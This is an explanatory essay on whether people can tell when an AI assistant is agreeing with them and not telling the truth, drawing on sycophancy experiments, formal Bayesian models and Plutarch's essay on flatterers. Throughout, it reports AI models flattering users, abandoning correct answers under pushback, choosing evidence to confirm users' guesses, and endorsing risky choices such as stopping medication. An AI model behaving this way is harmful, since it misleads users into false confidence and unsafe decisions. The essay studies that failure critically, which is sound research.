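# Can people tell when an AI is agreeing with them rather than telling them the truth?

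## What the safeguard is supposed to do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT write clear, confident prose and tend to agree with the person using them. A common view is that people can protect themselves from being misled, because a sensible adult notices flattery, gives it little weight and checks anything important. This is hard to do even in an ordinary exchange.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight language models thousands of real requests for personal advice and compared their replies with what people had written. One longboarder, after a couple of bad falls and a near miss with a car, wanted to be less cautious about getting hurt. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that becoming more fearless after an accident "is about rebuilding your confidence" and listed strategies. A person who answered the same request said the fear was normal, healthy and "a valuable friend".

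GPT-4o's reply gave the longboarder little sign that anything was wrong. It contains no obvious falsehood, pays no compliments, and is sensible enough as general advice about confidence. It is also very fluent, meaning that its grammar, order and confident tone make it easy to read, whatever its accuracy. The only sign of trouble is that it never raises the possibility that someone nearly hit by a car should stay careful. To notice that omission, the longboarder would need to have the objection in mind already, and someone who did would probably have asked a different question.

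Some cases are much easier to notice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that, according to the company's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted screenshots, and one of them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, showed ChatGPT calling a gag business idea genius and suggesting an investment of $30,000. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. People can therefore notice some of this behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether they notice the kind in the longboarder's case.

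### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the evidence does not warrant it. The dictionary meaning also includes a motive, usually self-interest, but most researchers now leave motive out because nobody can observe it in a model's output. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) traces a popular research definition to Sharma and colleagues, who call an answer sycophantic when it matches the user's beliefs in preference to the truth. That definition suits factual questions but does not quite cover the longboarder, who asserted nothing false. Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed the idea of social sycophancy, which is directed at the user's actions or self-image rather than at a factual claim.

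Studies have used the one word for at least four behaviours:

- Agreeing with a false claim. A student misdiagnoses a fault in a program and the chatbot answers, "Absolutely, your insight is well-founded". The example comes from an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who had instructed the chatbot to affirm whatever students believed.
- Abandoning a right answer under pushback. An assistant first tells a team lead that a colleague's missed deadline does not prove bad intent. The team lead replies, "I need you to take my side", and the assistant now calls the delay deliberate.
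- Praising the person. The same assistant describes the team lead's complaint as proof of exceptional leadership.
- Accepting a slanted framing. The longboarder's question assumes that caution is the problem, and GPT-4o answers within that assumption.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted these behaviours by whether the output concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered openly giving in to the user on a checkable claim, which includes the first two behaviours on the list. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and 16 covered subtly slanting subjective matters towards the user's view. Researchers have concentrated on the sycophancy that is easiest to score, which is probably also what users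 have the best chance of catching, because they can check the claim.

Different forms of sycophancy do not reliably occur together in the same model. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. It is the most sycophantic model on the one built on factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on the one built on personal advice. A user who has seen an assistant stand firm on arithmetic has therefore learned little about how it will respond when they describe a quarrel with their sister.

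Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Open flattery and validation of the person averaged 1.15, while the same deference conveyed through tone or softened feedback averaged 0.14, close to neutral. For behaviours concerning the user's position, openness made almost no difference. The researchers rated written descriptions, so the survey does not measure whether they would notice the behaviour in conversation. But it suggests that advice to "watch out for sycophancy" leaves people unsure what to watch for.

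The usual explanation for why assistants tend to agree with users is preference training, which teaches a model to produce the answers that people, or another model imitating their choices, rate higher. If raters reward agreement even slightly more often than they should, training makes agreement more likely. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the researchers agreed that preference training is the primary cause.

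### Warmth, warranted agreement and changes of mind

A user on guard against sycophancy can easily come to distrust the wrong things, including warmth. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), the source of the missed-deadline example, describes a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for saying so. An assistant can acknowledge that the humiliation hurt and still state that the earth is round. It can also be accurate but cold, lecturing him on physics and ignoring the hurt. *FIGS* scores accuracy and response to feelings separately, and its results show that current models can do well on one and badly on the other. Eight models failed between 26% and 64% of the time, but the conversations were written to provoke sycophancy, so these are not rates for everyday use. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%.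 On a separate set of scenarios, the same instruction raised the model's rate of failing to respond properly to the user's feelings from 0.9% to 15.5%.

Agreeing is also fine when the user is right, and an assistant should change its answer when the user brings new evidence. If the team lead shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits sabotaging the deadline, the assistant should now call the delay deliberate. This is the same answer as in the sycophantic case, but now the assistant gives it because of the evidence.

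Benchmarks have sometimes confused yielding to a user with learning from one. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, found sycophancy in 58% of interactions. SycEval counts every change in correctness after a challenge, including changes from wrong to right. Pulipaka and colleagues reran it on 400 questions with a newer assistant, and the stronger of their two automated graders flagged 40 answers. Their own scoring method cleared 20 of those. When they read the 20 by hand, they found that nine were valid corrections and that in the other eleven the assistant had kept a correct position, which the grader had misread. A user in the middle of a conversation could also mistake learning for yielding, or the reverse.

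### Influence that argues and influence that confirms

An assistant can influence people by arguing against their view or by confirming it, as a sycophantic assistant does. Most thinking about persuasion concerns attempts to change someone's view, such as those made by salesmen, campaign advertisements and debaters. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which Iyer summarises, a chatbot that validated people's political views made those views more extreme, while one that challenged them made them less extreme.

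Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare AI sycophancy to a mirror. They describe it as mostly reactive, appearing only after the user has revealed a stance, an interpretation or a feeling. It also usually happens in private, with no third person present to show doubt.

This matters for the safeguard because people tend to look for flaws in an argument against their view, but have no such prompt when they read their own view, better expressed. Two students in Bo and colleagues' experiment illustrate the difference, though they are too few to establish a general pattern. One doubted that their program had a particular fault. When the chatbot correctly replied that it did, the student dismissed the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. The chatbot confirmed the other student's mistaken idea, and the student took this as a sign of being on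 the right track.

Forewarning means telling people, before or during a conversation, that the source may try to sway or please them. Sycophancy is harder to warn people about than persuasion, because they have to distrust statements they agree with rather than ones they already dislike.

### Four steps that can each fail

The claim that people can protect themselves bundles together four separate abilities: noticing, discounting, checking and correcting.

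Noticing means realising that the assistant's agreement may not rest on the evidence. The longboarder had little chance of noticing. A common proxy for this step is perceived objectivity, which is how impartial users rate or describe the assistant as being. If they rate a sycophantic assistant as impartial, they have probably not noticed. Early impressions may mislead them, since 94% of the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues located came after the assistant's first reply.

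Discounting means giving the agreement less weight. Noticing sycophancy does not automatically lead people to do this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite several studies in which some people who spotted sycophancy became more sceptical while others welcomed it; one participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". People can also discount the wrong part of an answer. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes research at MIT that separates a flattering tone from a shift in the answer itself towards the user's belief. A reader who ignores the compliments is still left with the shifted answer. How much to discount agreement depends on how much more likely the assistant is to agree when the user is right than when the user is wrong, which statisticians call a likelihood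 ratio.

Checking means getting evidence that does not depend on the assistant's agreement. Discounting that agreement alone makes people less sure but does not tell them what is true. A longboarder who ignores GPT-4o's encouragement, for example, knows no more than before about the danger of the road. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users who compared its answers with other models, search results or books, and from some who posed as a different person to see whether its answer changed. Others only ask the same assistant whether it is sure, but an assistant that gives in to pressure may do so again.

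Correcting means changing the belief or the plan. People usually fail at this step through over-reliance, which means acting on wrong or unhelpful AI output that they could have rejected. The second of Bo and colleagues' two students spent several turns trying to repair irrelevant code from the chatbot, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The student had some sense of the problem but no other way forward. A related failure, automation bias, is the tendency of people supervising a machine to accept its output without enough scrutiny. It can stop the process much earlier, before anyone thinks to check.

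If, for illustration, a person manages each of the four steps 80% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, they complete the whole sequence only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Someone who looks up every drug dose out of habit can skip the sequence, because they don't need to notice anything about the chatbot's manner. But nobody looks up everything, and people rely on noticing to know when an unplanned check is worth the trouble.

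### Why distrust is not enough

Discernment is a better measure of the safeguard than scepticism. It is the gap between how readily a person accepts true or warranted output and how readily they accept false or unwarranted output. The numbers in this table are invented.

| User | Accepts warranted output | Accepts unwarranted output | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
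| Distrusts almost everything | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Ordinary user before a warning | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| The same user after a warning | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| User who checks well | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

A user who distrusts almost everything accepts little bad advice but rejects good advice just as often as bad, so whether the assistant is right makes no difference to whether the user accepts its answer. Given 100 warranted answers and 100 unwarranted ones, this user makes 100 mistakes, as does a user who believes almost everything. The warning in the table halves the acceptance of bad output, but the user makes 80 mistakes both before and after it. If most of an assistant's output is sound, blanket distrust leads to more mistakes than blanket belief. An experiment that shows people only bad answers therefore can't establish whether they are distinguishing good answers from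 bad or are just wary of all of them.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Researchers use formal models to study discounting by working out how a perfect reasoner would treat agreement from a source that agrees too much. Chandra and colleagues conclude that even a user who fully knows the chatbot's strategy can become more likely to spiral into a false belief. Such a model cannot show whether real people notice excessive agreement, because it assumes that they do.

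Tests of AI systems measure how much sycophancy there is for people to notice. As *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out, researchers mostly run these tests without human participants, so the tests don't cover any of the four steps.

Usage records show what the assistant wrote and what the user typed next. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. Logs can show a user building on such a message or pushing back against it, but they don't record doubts the user never typed or a phone call to a friend. The logs in this study also come from conversations that went badly, so they cannot show how common such conversations are.

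Surveys and users' own accounts are good evidence of what people do once they notice sycophancy. They are nearly useless for estimating how many people notice, since anyone who missed it can't report it. Case reports have a similar gap. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. If accurate, that case shows what is at stake when every step of the safeguard fails. But some of the best-known examples from April 2025 came from people testing the system. One tester, who had already noticed the sycophancy, was only pretending to have paranoid delusions, VentureBeat reports.

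Controlled experiments can in principle test all four steps, if the researchers know the right answers and record both what people say and what they do. Bo and colleagues came close. They had 24 students debug two programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a more corrective chatbot. They quizzed the students on their beliefs before and after, logged every change to the code, and then asked what differences the students had seen. But they instructed the sycophantic chatbot never to contradict a student or hint at a better idea, and each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Such a study can show that the steps fail when beginners briefly use a strongly agreeable chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of how often they fail when someone has used an ordinary assistant for months.

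## What a source that agrees too easily can tell you

People were trying to tell agreement from honest judgement long before chatbots. Around the end of the first century AD, the Greek essayist Plutarch wrote *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (1927 translation), usually called "How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend" in English. He addressed its advice to Philopappus, a prince whose rank attracted flatterers. Plutarch compares the flatterer to water, which takes the shape of whatever vessel holds it. He describes how, when Plato came to Syracuse and its ruler Dionysius took up philosophy, the palace filled with dust from all the courtiers drawing geometrical diagrams. When Dionysius tired of Plato and went back to wine, the courtiers did the same.

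Plutarch's test uses this habit. You pretend to change your mind and see whether the other person follows. If you criticise a friend, the flatterer replies that you were slow to see through him, and if you later praise the same friend, the flatterer is delighted for you both. An honest companion would not agree both times, because the friend has not changed.

The test works only if you give no reasons for your change of mind, since an honest companion may well follow a good reason. The question also needs an answer that stays the same. Plutarch suggests announcing that you will give up public life for a quiet one, then reversing, but a sincere friend might see merit in both. The flatterer must also not realise that you are testing him. Plutarch knew that skilled flatterers adapt. He warned against "the man who does not seem to flatter" and described flatterers who make a show of frankness.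 Someone who contradicts you about small things will look independent if you test them only on small things.

Passing the test shows that an adviser's answer does not depend on yours. The adviser may still be a bad one, because someone who is stubborn and wrong would also pass.

### How much a yes is worth

Plutarch sorted companions into flatterers and friends, but an AI assistant can fall anywhere in between. It may agree with right ideas more often than with wrong ones and still agree far too often with both. How much its agreement then tells you depends on the likelihood ratio, here the chance of a yes to a right idea divided by the chance of a yes to a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds you started with by this ratio:

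odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes if right) ÷ P(yes if wrong)

Suppose you think your idea is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. The table compares two invented assistants.

| | Agreeable assistant | Discriminating assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses right ideas | 95% | 90% |
| Endorses wrong ideas | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.19 | 4.5 |
| Your belief after a yes | 54% | 82% |
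| Your belief after a no | 20% | 11% |

Counting cases gives the same result. Given 100 right ideas and 100 wrong ones, the agreeable assistant endorses 95 of the right ideas and 80 of the wrong ones, so 95 of its 175 endorsements (54%) go to right ideas. The discriminating assistant endorses 90 of the right ideas and 20 of the wrong ones, so 90 of its 110 endorsements (82%) go to right ideas.

A user who mistakes the agreeable assistant for the discriminating one will be 82% confident they are right when only 54% confidence is warranted. The mistake is easy to make because the agreeable assistant is slightly better at recognising right ideas. Someone who remembers the good ideas it backed but never hears about the bad ones would rate it as more reliable.

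A no from the agreeable assistant is far more informative than a yes. The assistant rejects 5% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones, so a no is four times as likely when the idea is wrong, and it lowers the user's belief that the idea is right from 50% to 20%. That is nearly as informative as a no from the discriminating assistant. But the user seldom gets a no, because the agreeable assistant rejects only 25 of the 200 ideas.

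The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten of someone's business ideas is good, a yes from the agreeable assistant raises the chance that a given idea is good to 12%. A yes from the discriminating assistant raises it to 33%, so the idea is still more likely to be bad than good.

Users don't know these rates, and ordinary use doesn't reveal them. They see only how often the assistant agrees overall. If half of a user's ideas are right, the agreeable assistant endorses 87.5% of all their ideas and the discriminating one endorses 55%. But a user who believes that nine in ten of their ideas are right would expect even the discriminating assistant to endorse 83%, so 87.5% would not make them suspicious. Plutarch's essay, titled *How to know a flatterer from a friend* in another translation, opens with a related point from Plato, that self-love makes us unable to judge ourselves.

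Plutarch's test partly avoids this problem, because you don't need to know which position is right. If you propose an idea on one occasion and its opposite on another, one of them must be wrong. If each answer is independent of the other, the agreeable assistant endorses both 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80), and the discriminating one does so 18% of the time.

Five independent yeses from the agreeable assistant would raise belief from 50% to 70%. Yeses are independent if, given whether the idea is right, one yes does not make another more likely. A second yes from the same assistant usually isn't independent, because whatever produced the first, such as the user's evident attachment to the idea, is still there. If an assistant that has said yes once will always say yes again, each later yes has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief should stay at 54% however often you ask. A user who mistakes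 this assistant for a discriminating one and treats its answers as independent will be 99% sure after three yeses.

### Evidence that fits whatever you already think

When assistants agree, they usually give reasons and examples, which feel more like evidence than a bare yes does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out what happens when the assistant picks its examples to suit the user's hypothesis.

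In their model, a user has seen some data and considers several hypotheses possible. The user tells a chatbot one of them, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly they believe each. An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's choice and reports examples from the real world. As these accumulate, the user comes to believe whichever hypothesis predicts the real world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead generates examples as if the hypothesis the user stated were true. The user doesn't know this and updates their beliefs as if the examples came from the real world.

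This update is circular. The chatbot chose the example because the user had named the hypothesis, and it would have chosen the same way if the hypothesis were false. The example's real likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whatever the user thinks it is. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over users, belief is the same after the exchange as before it.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose a coin lands on one side two times in three, and each person in a group thinks heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Half of them tell the chatbot "heads", and it makes up a toss as if the coin favoured heads. Their average belief that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to about 56%. Among the half who say "tails", it falls to about 44%. The average across the whole group is still 50%, and the group has learned nothing about the coin, but its two halves now disagree.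 If everyone keeps telling the chatbot their first guess, further reports will push each half towards certainty that its guess was right.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "goes up by two". If they then look only at sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12, they never find out that the real rule is broader. In this version the rule was "all three numbers are even", and an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences. The 557 online participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences. After each one they stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers varied how the agent chose the new sequences.

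| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's guess but fit the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Some of the planned comparisons are less certain. People found the rule more often when they saw sequences that didn't fit their guess than when they saw sequences that did (14.1% against 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant, though the difference in confidence clearly was. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave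 no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences. If about the same share of the random group gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's rate.

In a fifth group, the agent had instructions to validate participants' thinking and make them feel intelligent, but none about sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the default rate. The numbers are small, but the choice of examples seems to have done more damage than compliments would. It is also unclear whether the default behaviour was an attempt to please. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. The effect on participants is the same either way, and those watching for flattery would have found none.

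The task was abstract, the stakes were low, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. Nobody had told the participants that the examples might be slanted, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

### A perfectly rational user who knows about the bias

Chandra and colleagues study that question in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating a user who makes no reasoning errors. They built the model to explain how real users come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations.

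The user wants to know, for example, whether vaccines are safe. They are safe, but she starts out only 50% sure of it. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one. When it replies impartially, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, true or not. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

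They first tried a user who believes the chatbot is impartial. If it is, she almost never reaches that point. At a sycophancy rate of only 10% she does so significantly more often, and at 100%, half the time. A few chance pieces of bad evidence make her more likely to voice a doubt. The chatbot then supports the doubt, which makes her more likely to voice it again. A chatbot that makes up evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misleads her less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero.

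Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to report. If the day's news includes a study finding no link between vaccines and autism and a report of one child's allergic reaction, the chatbot can tell a worried user only about the reaction.

They then told the user how the chatbot works, but not its sycophancy rate. She initially considered every rate equally likely, and inferred the rate and the truth about vaccines together. Spirals became much rarer at every rate, but at rates from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards they declined, because so much agreement revealed that the chatbot was sycophantic. When the chatbot could state only truths, the informed user still had a raised risk of spiralling at every rate from 20% upwards. She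 was more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as sycophancy.

Someone who correctly understands her source will be wrong about one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. So the informed user, starting from even odds, can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to the user who trusts the chatbot, so within the model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". With a very sycophantic chatbot, though, the informed user typically stays near 50%, because she has correctly decided not to rely on the chatbot and has nothing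 else to learn from.

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper bound on how robust real people can be. I think this is true of how people reason from the evidence they're given, but not of how they gather it. The simulated user always says what she thinks, consults nobody else and never ends the conversation. A real person could run Plutarch's test by stating an opinion they don't hold, and might learn the chatbot's habits much faster. Real people also rarely start at even odds on an outlandish claim, and in the model, spirals are less common when the user starts with a stronger belief in the truth.

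It is hard to say where actual assistants fall on the model's scale. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, but that count includes valid corrections. According to Batista and Griffiths, changes from right to wrong made up 14.7% of SycEval's cases. Neither figure measures exactly the same thing as the model's rate. If the lower one is closer, assistants are in the range where even an ideal user has trouble noticing that they agree too easily.

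### The case that people are hard to fool

Both models describe a user who takes in whatever evidence arrives. According to a well-developed line of work in cognitive science, real people are much more selective. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from an evolutionary argument. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but speakers' interests often differ from their listeners', and listening would stop being worthwhile if listeners were routinely misled. Since people do depend on communication, they must be able to sort good information from bad well enough to benefit overall. *Epistemic Vigilance* names this ability in its title.

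People can be vigilant and still trust each other a great deal. "Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) compares this to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll without fear of collision because everyone is half-consciously watching where others are going. They pay more attention when someone staggers or looks aggressive.

Listeners check both the source and the content. A good source is competent, meaning it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Checking the content takes little extra effort, because people already call up related beliefs to understand a remark, and they look more closely if it contradicts those beliefs. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he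 is 22, you will doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil is a doctor.

A rival view is that people believe first and check afterwards, if at all. *Belief*, a philosophical paper defending this view, describes believing as automatic and rejecting as effortful. The best-known evidence for the view comes from experiments by Daniel Gilbert, who showed people statements about invented facts, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted while seeing FALSE tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically.

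Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has made the fullest case that people's vigilance works well. He reached that conclusion after reviewing the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), and his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* adds many historical examples of failed persuasion. Campaign flyers and automated calls have a net effect close to zero on presidential elections. Medieval priests despaired of peasants who would not adopt Christian precepts, and Nazi propaganda barely persuaded its audience. Mercier thinks people err mostly by rejecting true and useful messages, such as those about vaccines. A critical review of the book, Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, accepts that people are selective about what they believe but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

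If Mercier is right, much of the worry about AI persuasion is overblown, because people would resist a chatbot that tried to talk them out of firmly held views, just as they resisted the priests.

### When the message matches the belief

People's defence against false claims is weakest with a sycophantic assistant, because they check what they are told for conflicts with what they already believe, and the assistant does not try to talk them out of their views. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier writes that vigilance leads us to reject messages that conflict with our prior beliefs, unless we trust the source or it gives good arguments. In his book, he explains many popular errors, such as the idea that the earth is flat, by their fit with people's intuitions, and says that someone with nothing else to go on would accept them at once.

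*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) applies the theory to AI and counts readers as well calibrated when they trust a claim that their own knowledge gives them no reason to doubt, even if the claim is false. The longboarder who wanted to be less cautious fits this description. Their vigilance worked as it should, but they knew nothing that would have made them doubt the claim.

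Checking the source doesn't help much either. People judge competence partly by track record, and they often judge the track record by their own beliefs. If you are fairly sure you are right and the assistant agrees, it seems to have given another correct answer. Flattery can therefore make people more likely to trust later flattery. Benevolence is also hard to judge. Plutarch's flatterers wanted favours from powerful men, so a suspicious prince could ask what each of them stood to gain. An assistant has no such obvious motive, and its manner is helpful.

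The evolutionary argument is also weaker here, because it relies on listeners penalising speakers who mislead them, which keeps most communication honest. Listeners can only penalise speakers they catch. If they mistake agreement for accuracy, they will reward it, as seems to happen in preference training. Sperber and colleagues themselves say that people reason well in groups that disagree, because they are good at finding arguments for their own side and flaws in the other side's. Without dissent, people become overconfident or adopt more extreme versions of what they already thought.

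A message that matches your beliefs can do harm by making you more confident in them, even if it gives you no new ones. A defender of Mercier who replied that it can't do much damage, since you believed it already, would be overlooking this effect. People act on a belief once they are sure enough of it, and someone who merely wonders about a vaccine may still keep the appointment. The participants in the number puzzle who received fitting sequences became more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong.

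A stronger reply is the evidence that assistants do more than agree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with others and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision. The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chats would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

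The chats brought people closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and raised accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. As expected, the more sycophantic model weakened the convergence, but even it did not push people detectably further apart than having no chat at all.

The most likely explanation is that the assistant told people things they had not considered. If it gives 63% more arguments for your side than against, 38% of its arguments are still against, and you may not have thought of any of them. Both formal models leave this out, because their chatbots' sycophantic replies contain only support. The number puzzle was similar, since participants had no evidence except the sequences. I therefore expect sycophancy to do most harm where the assistant has little to add to the user's account, as with a quarrel that only the user witnessed, and less where it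 knows a lot that the user doesn't. The decision experiment had few cases where the assistant had little to add.

It also offers little evidence that being on guard protected people. The effects did not differ significantly between participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a notable drawback of AI tools and those who did not.

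## Experiments on whether users notice that an assistant is agreeing with them

Testing whether people notice sycophancy is difficult because asking about it alerts them to it. Someone asked "Did the assistant seem to be flattering you?" may say yes without having thought about it before. If researchers wait for people to bring it up, they miss those who noticed and kept quiet. Most researchers have compromised by asking open questions, or by asking people to rate how biased, sincere or trustworthy the assistant seemed. These measures can produce different results for the same conversation.

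### Two chatbots that seemed alike

In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, 24 students each debugged two machine-learning programs, using both a sycophantic chatbot and a more corrective one. One program predicted which people had high incomes and the other predicted which wines were good, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. A separate AI model read every message a student sent and gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The corrective chatbot tended to correct them, while the sycophantic one affirmed them. The researchers didn't tell the students that the chatbots behaved differently, and they asked an open question at the end of the experiment.

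When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, half of the students (12) said none. Another five mentioned differences such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. Seven described something related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot agreed with them more or offered fewer alternatives. The headline figure, that 71% of users did not notice the sycophancy, combines the first two groups. Bo and colleagues say in one place that these 17 students detected no differences at all, but only 12 of them reported that.

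With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. They spent about 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot over-relying on it, which here meant making a wrong change to the program on its recommendation, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

The students' behaviour also suggests that most of them hadn't noticed. They acted on advice about equally often whichever chatbot they used. If they had grown suspicious of the sycophantic one, they would probably have acted on its advice less. Following worse advice as readily as better advice suggests that they had trouble telling the two apart, although each chatbot gave some of both.

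Participants did notice some differences between the two chatbots. On seven-point scales, they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but rated the corrective one higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged when using it and thought their program had improved more. The evidence for these three differences is weak, because none would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing eight ratings.

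Several students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked anything open-ended. One of the seven who identified the sycophancy also said that "it could have been the way I prompted".

The students in Bo and colleagues' study used each of two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, on a different program and asked them different questions, so they never saw how both would answer the same one. An outside expert compared the two chatbots' replies to a sample of misconceived questions and judged the sycophantic chatbot's reply more validating 77% of the time, so the difference was fairly easy to see with both replies side by side.

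Knowing about sycophancy did not obviously help. In the interviews, 12 students described real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with them. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of these 12 identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The student who blamed their own questions was one of those who knew about sycophancy. This student treated an agreeable tone as a reason to doubt an answer and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". But both chatbots in the experiment were pleasant, so their tone was little help in detecting sycophancy.

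Some of the seven noticed too late, including the student who had spent several turns trying to fix the chatbot's irrelevant code. Another also relied too heavily on the sycophantic chatbot, and explained afterwards, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any". The same student said that a chatbot should correct them if they were wrong. Someone who expects this will take not being corrected as a sign that they are right.

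The 29% estimate could be too high or too low for everyday use. The sessions were short, and longer use might have made the sycophancy more obvious. Many students who first said they saw no differences also came up with some when the interviewer pressed them. But this chatbot was probably more sycophantic than most, and ordinary users seldom have a second one to compare it with.

Bo and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted noticing, such as knowledge of machine learning and how often students used chatbots. They found none, but because only seven students noticed, they could have detected only a very strong relationship. The sycophantic chatbot did less harm to frequent chatbot users, as measured by their confidence in true and false statements about the program. Some of these users may have had working habits that protected them even though they never identified the problem.

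### When the answer can be checked

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro asked 100 people to answer questions with known right answers. One group had help from a version of ChatGPT set up to be sycophantic, and the other from the standard version. Everyone had to use the assistant at first and could later choose whether to continue. People in the sycophantic group, who could check what their assistant told them, trusted it less than the other group trusted theirs, both in what they said and in what they did.

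This does not show that they recognised sycophancy, because they may have noticed that the assistant was often wrong without realising that its errors came from agreeing with them. Noticing the errors is still enough for self-protection, since people can stop relying on a source without knowing why it gets facts wrong.

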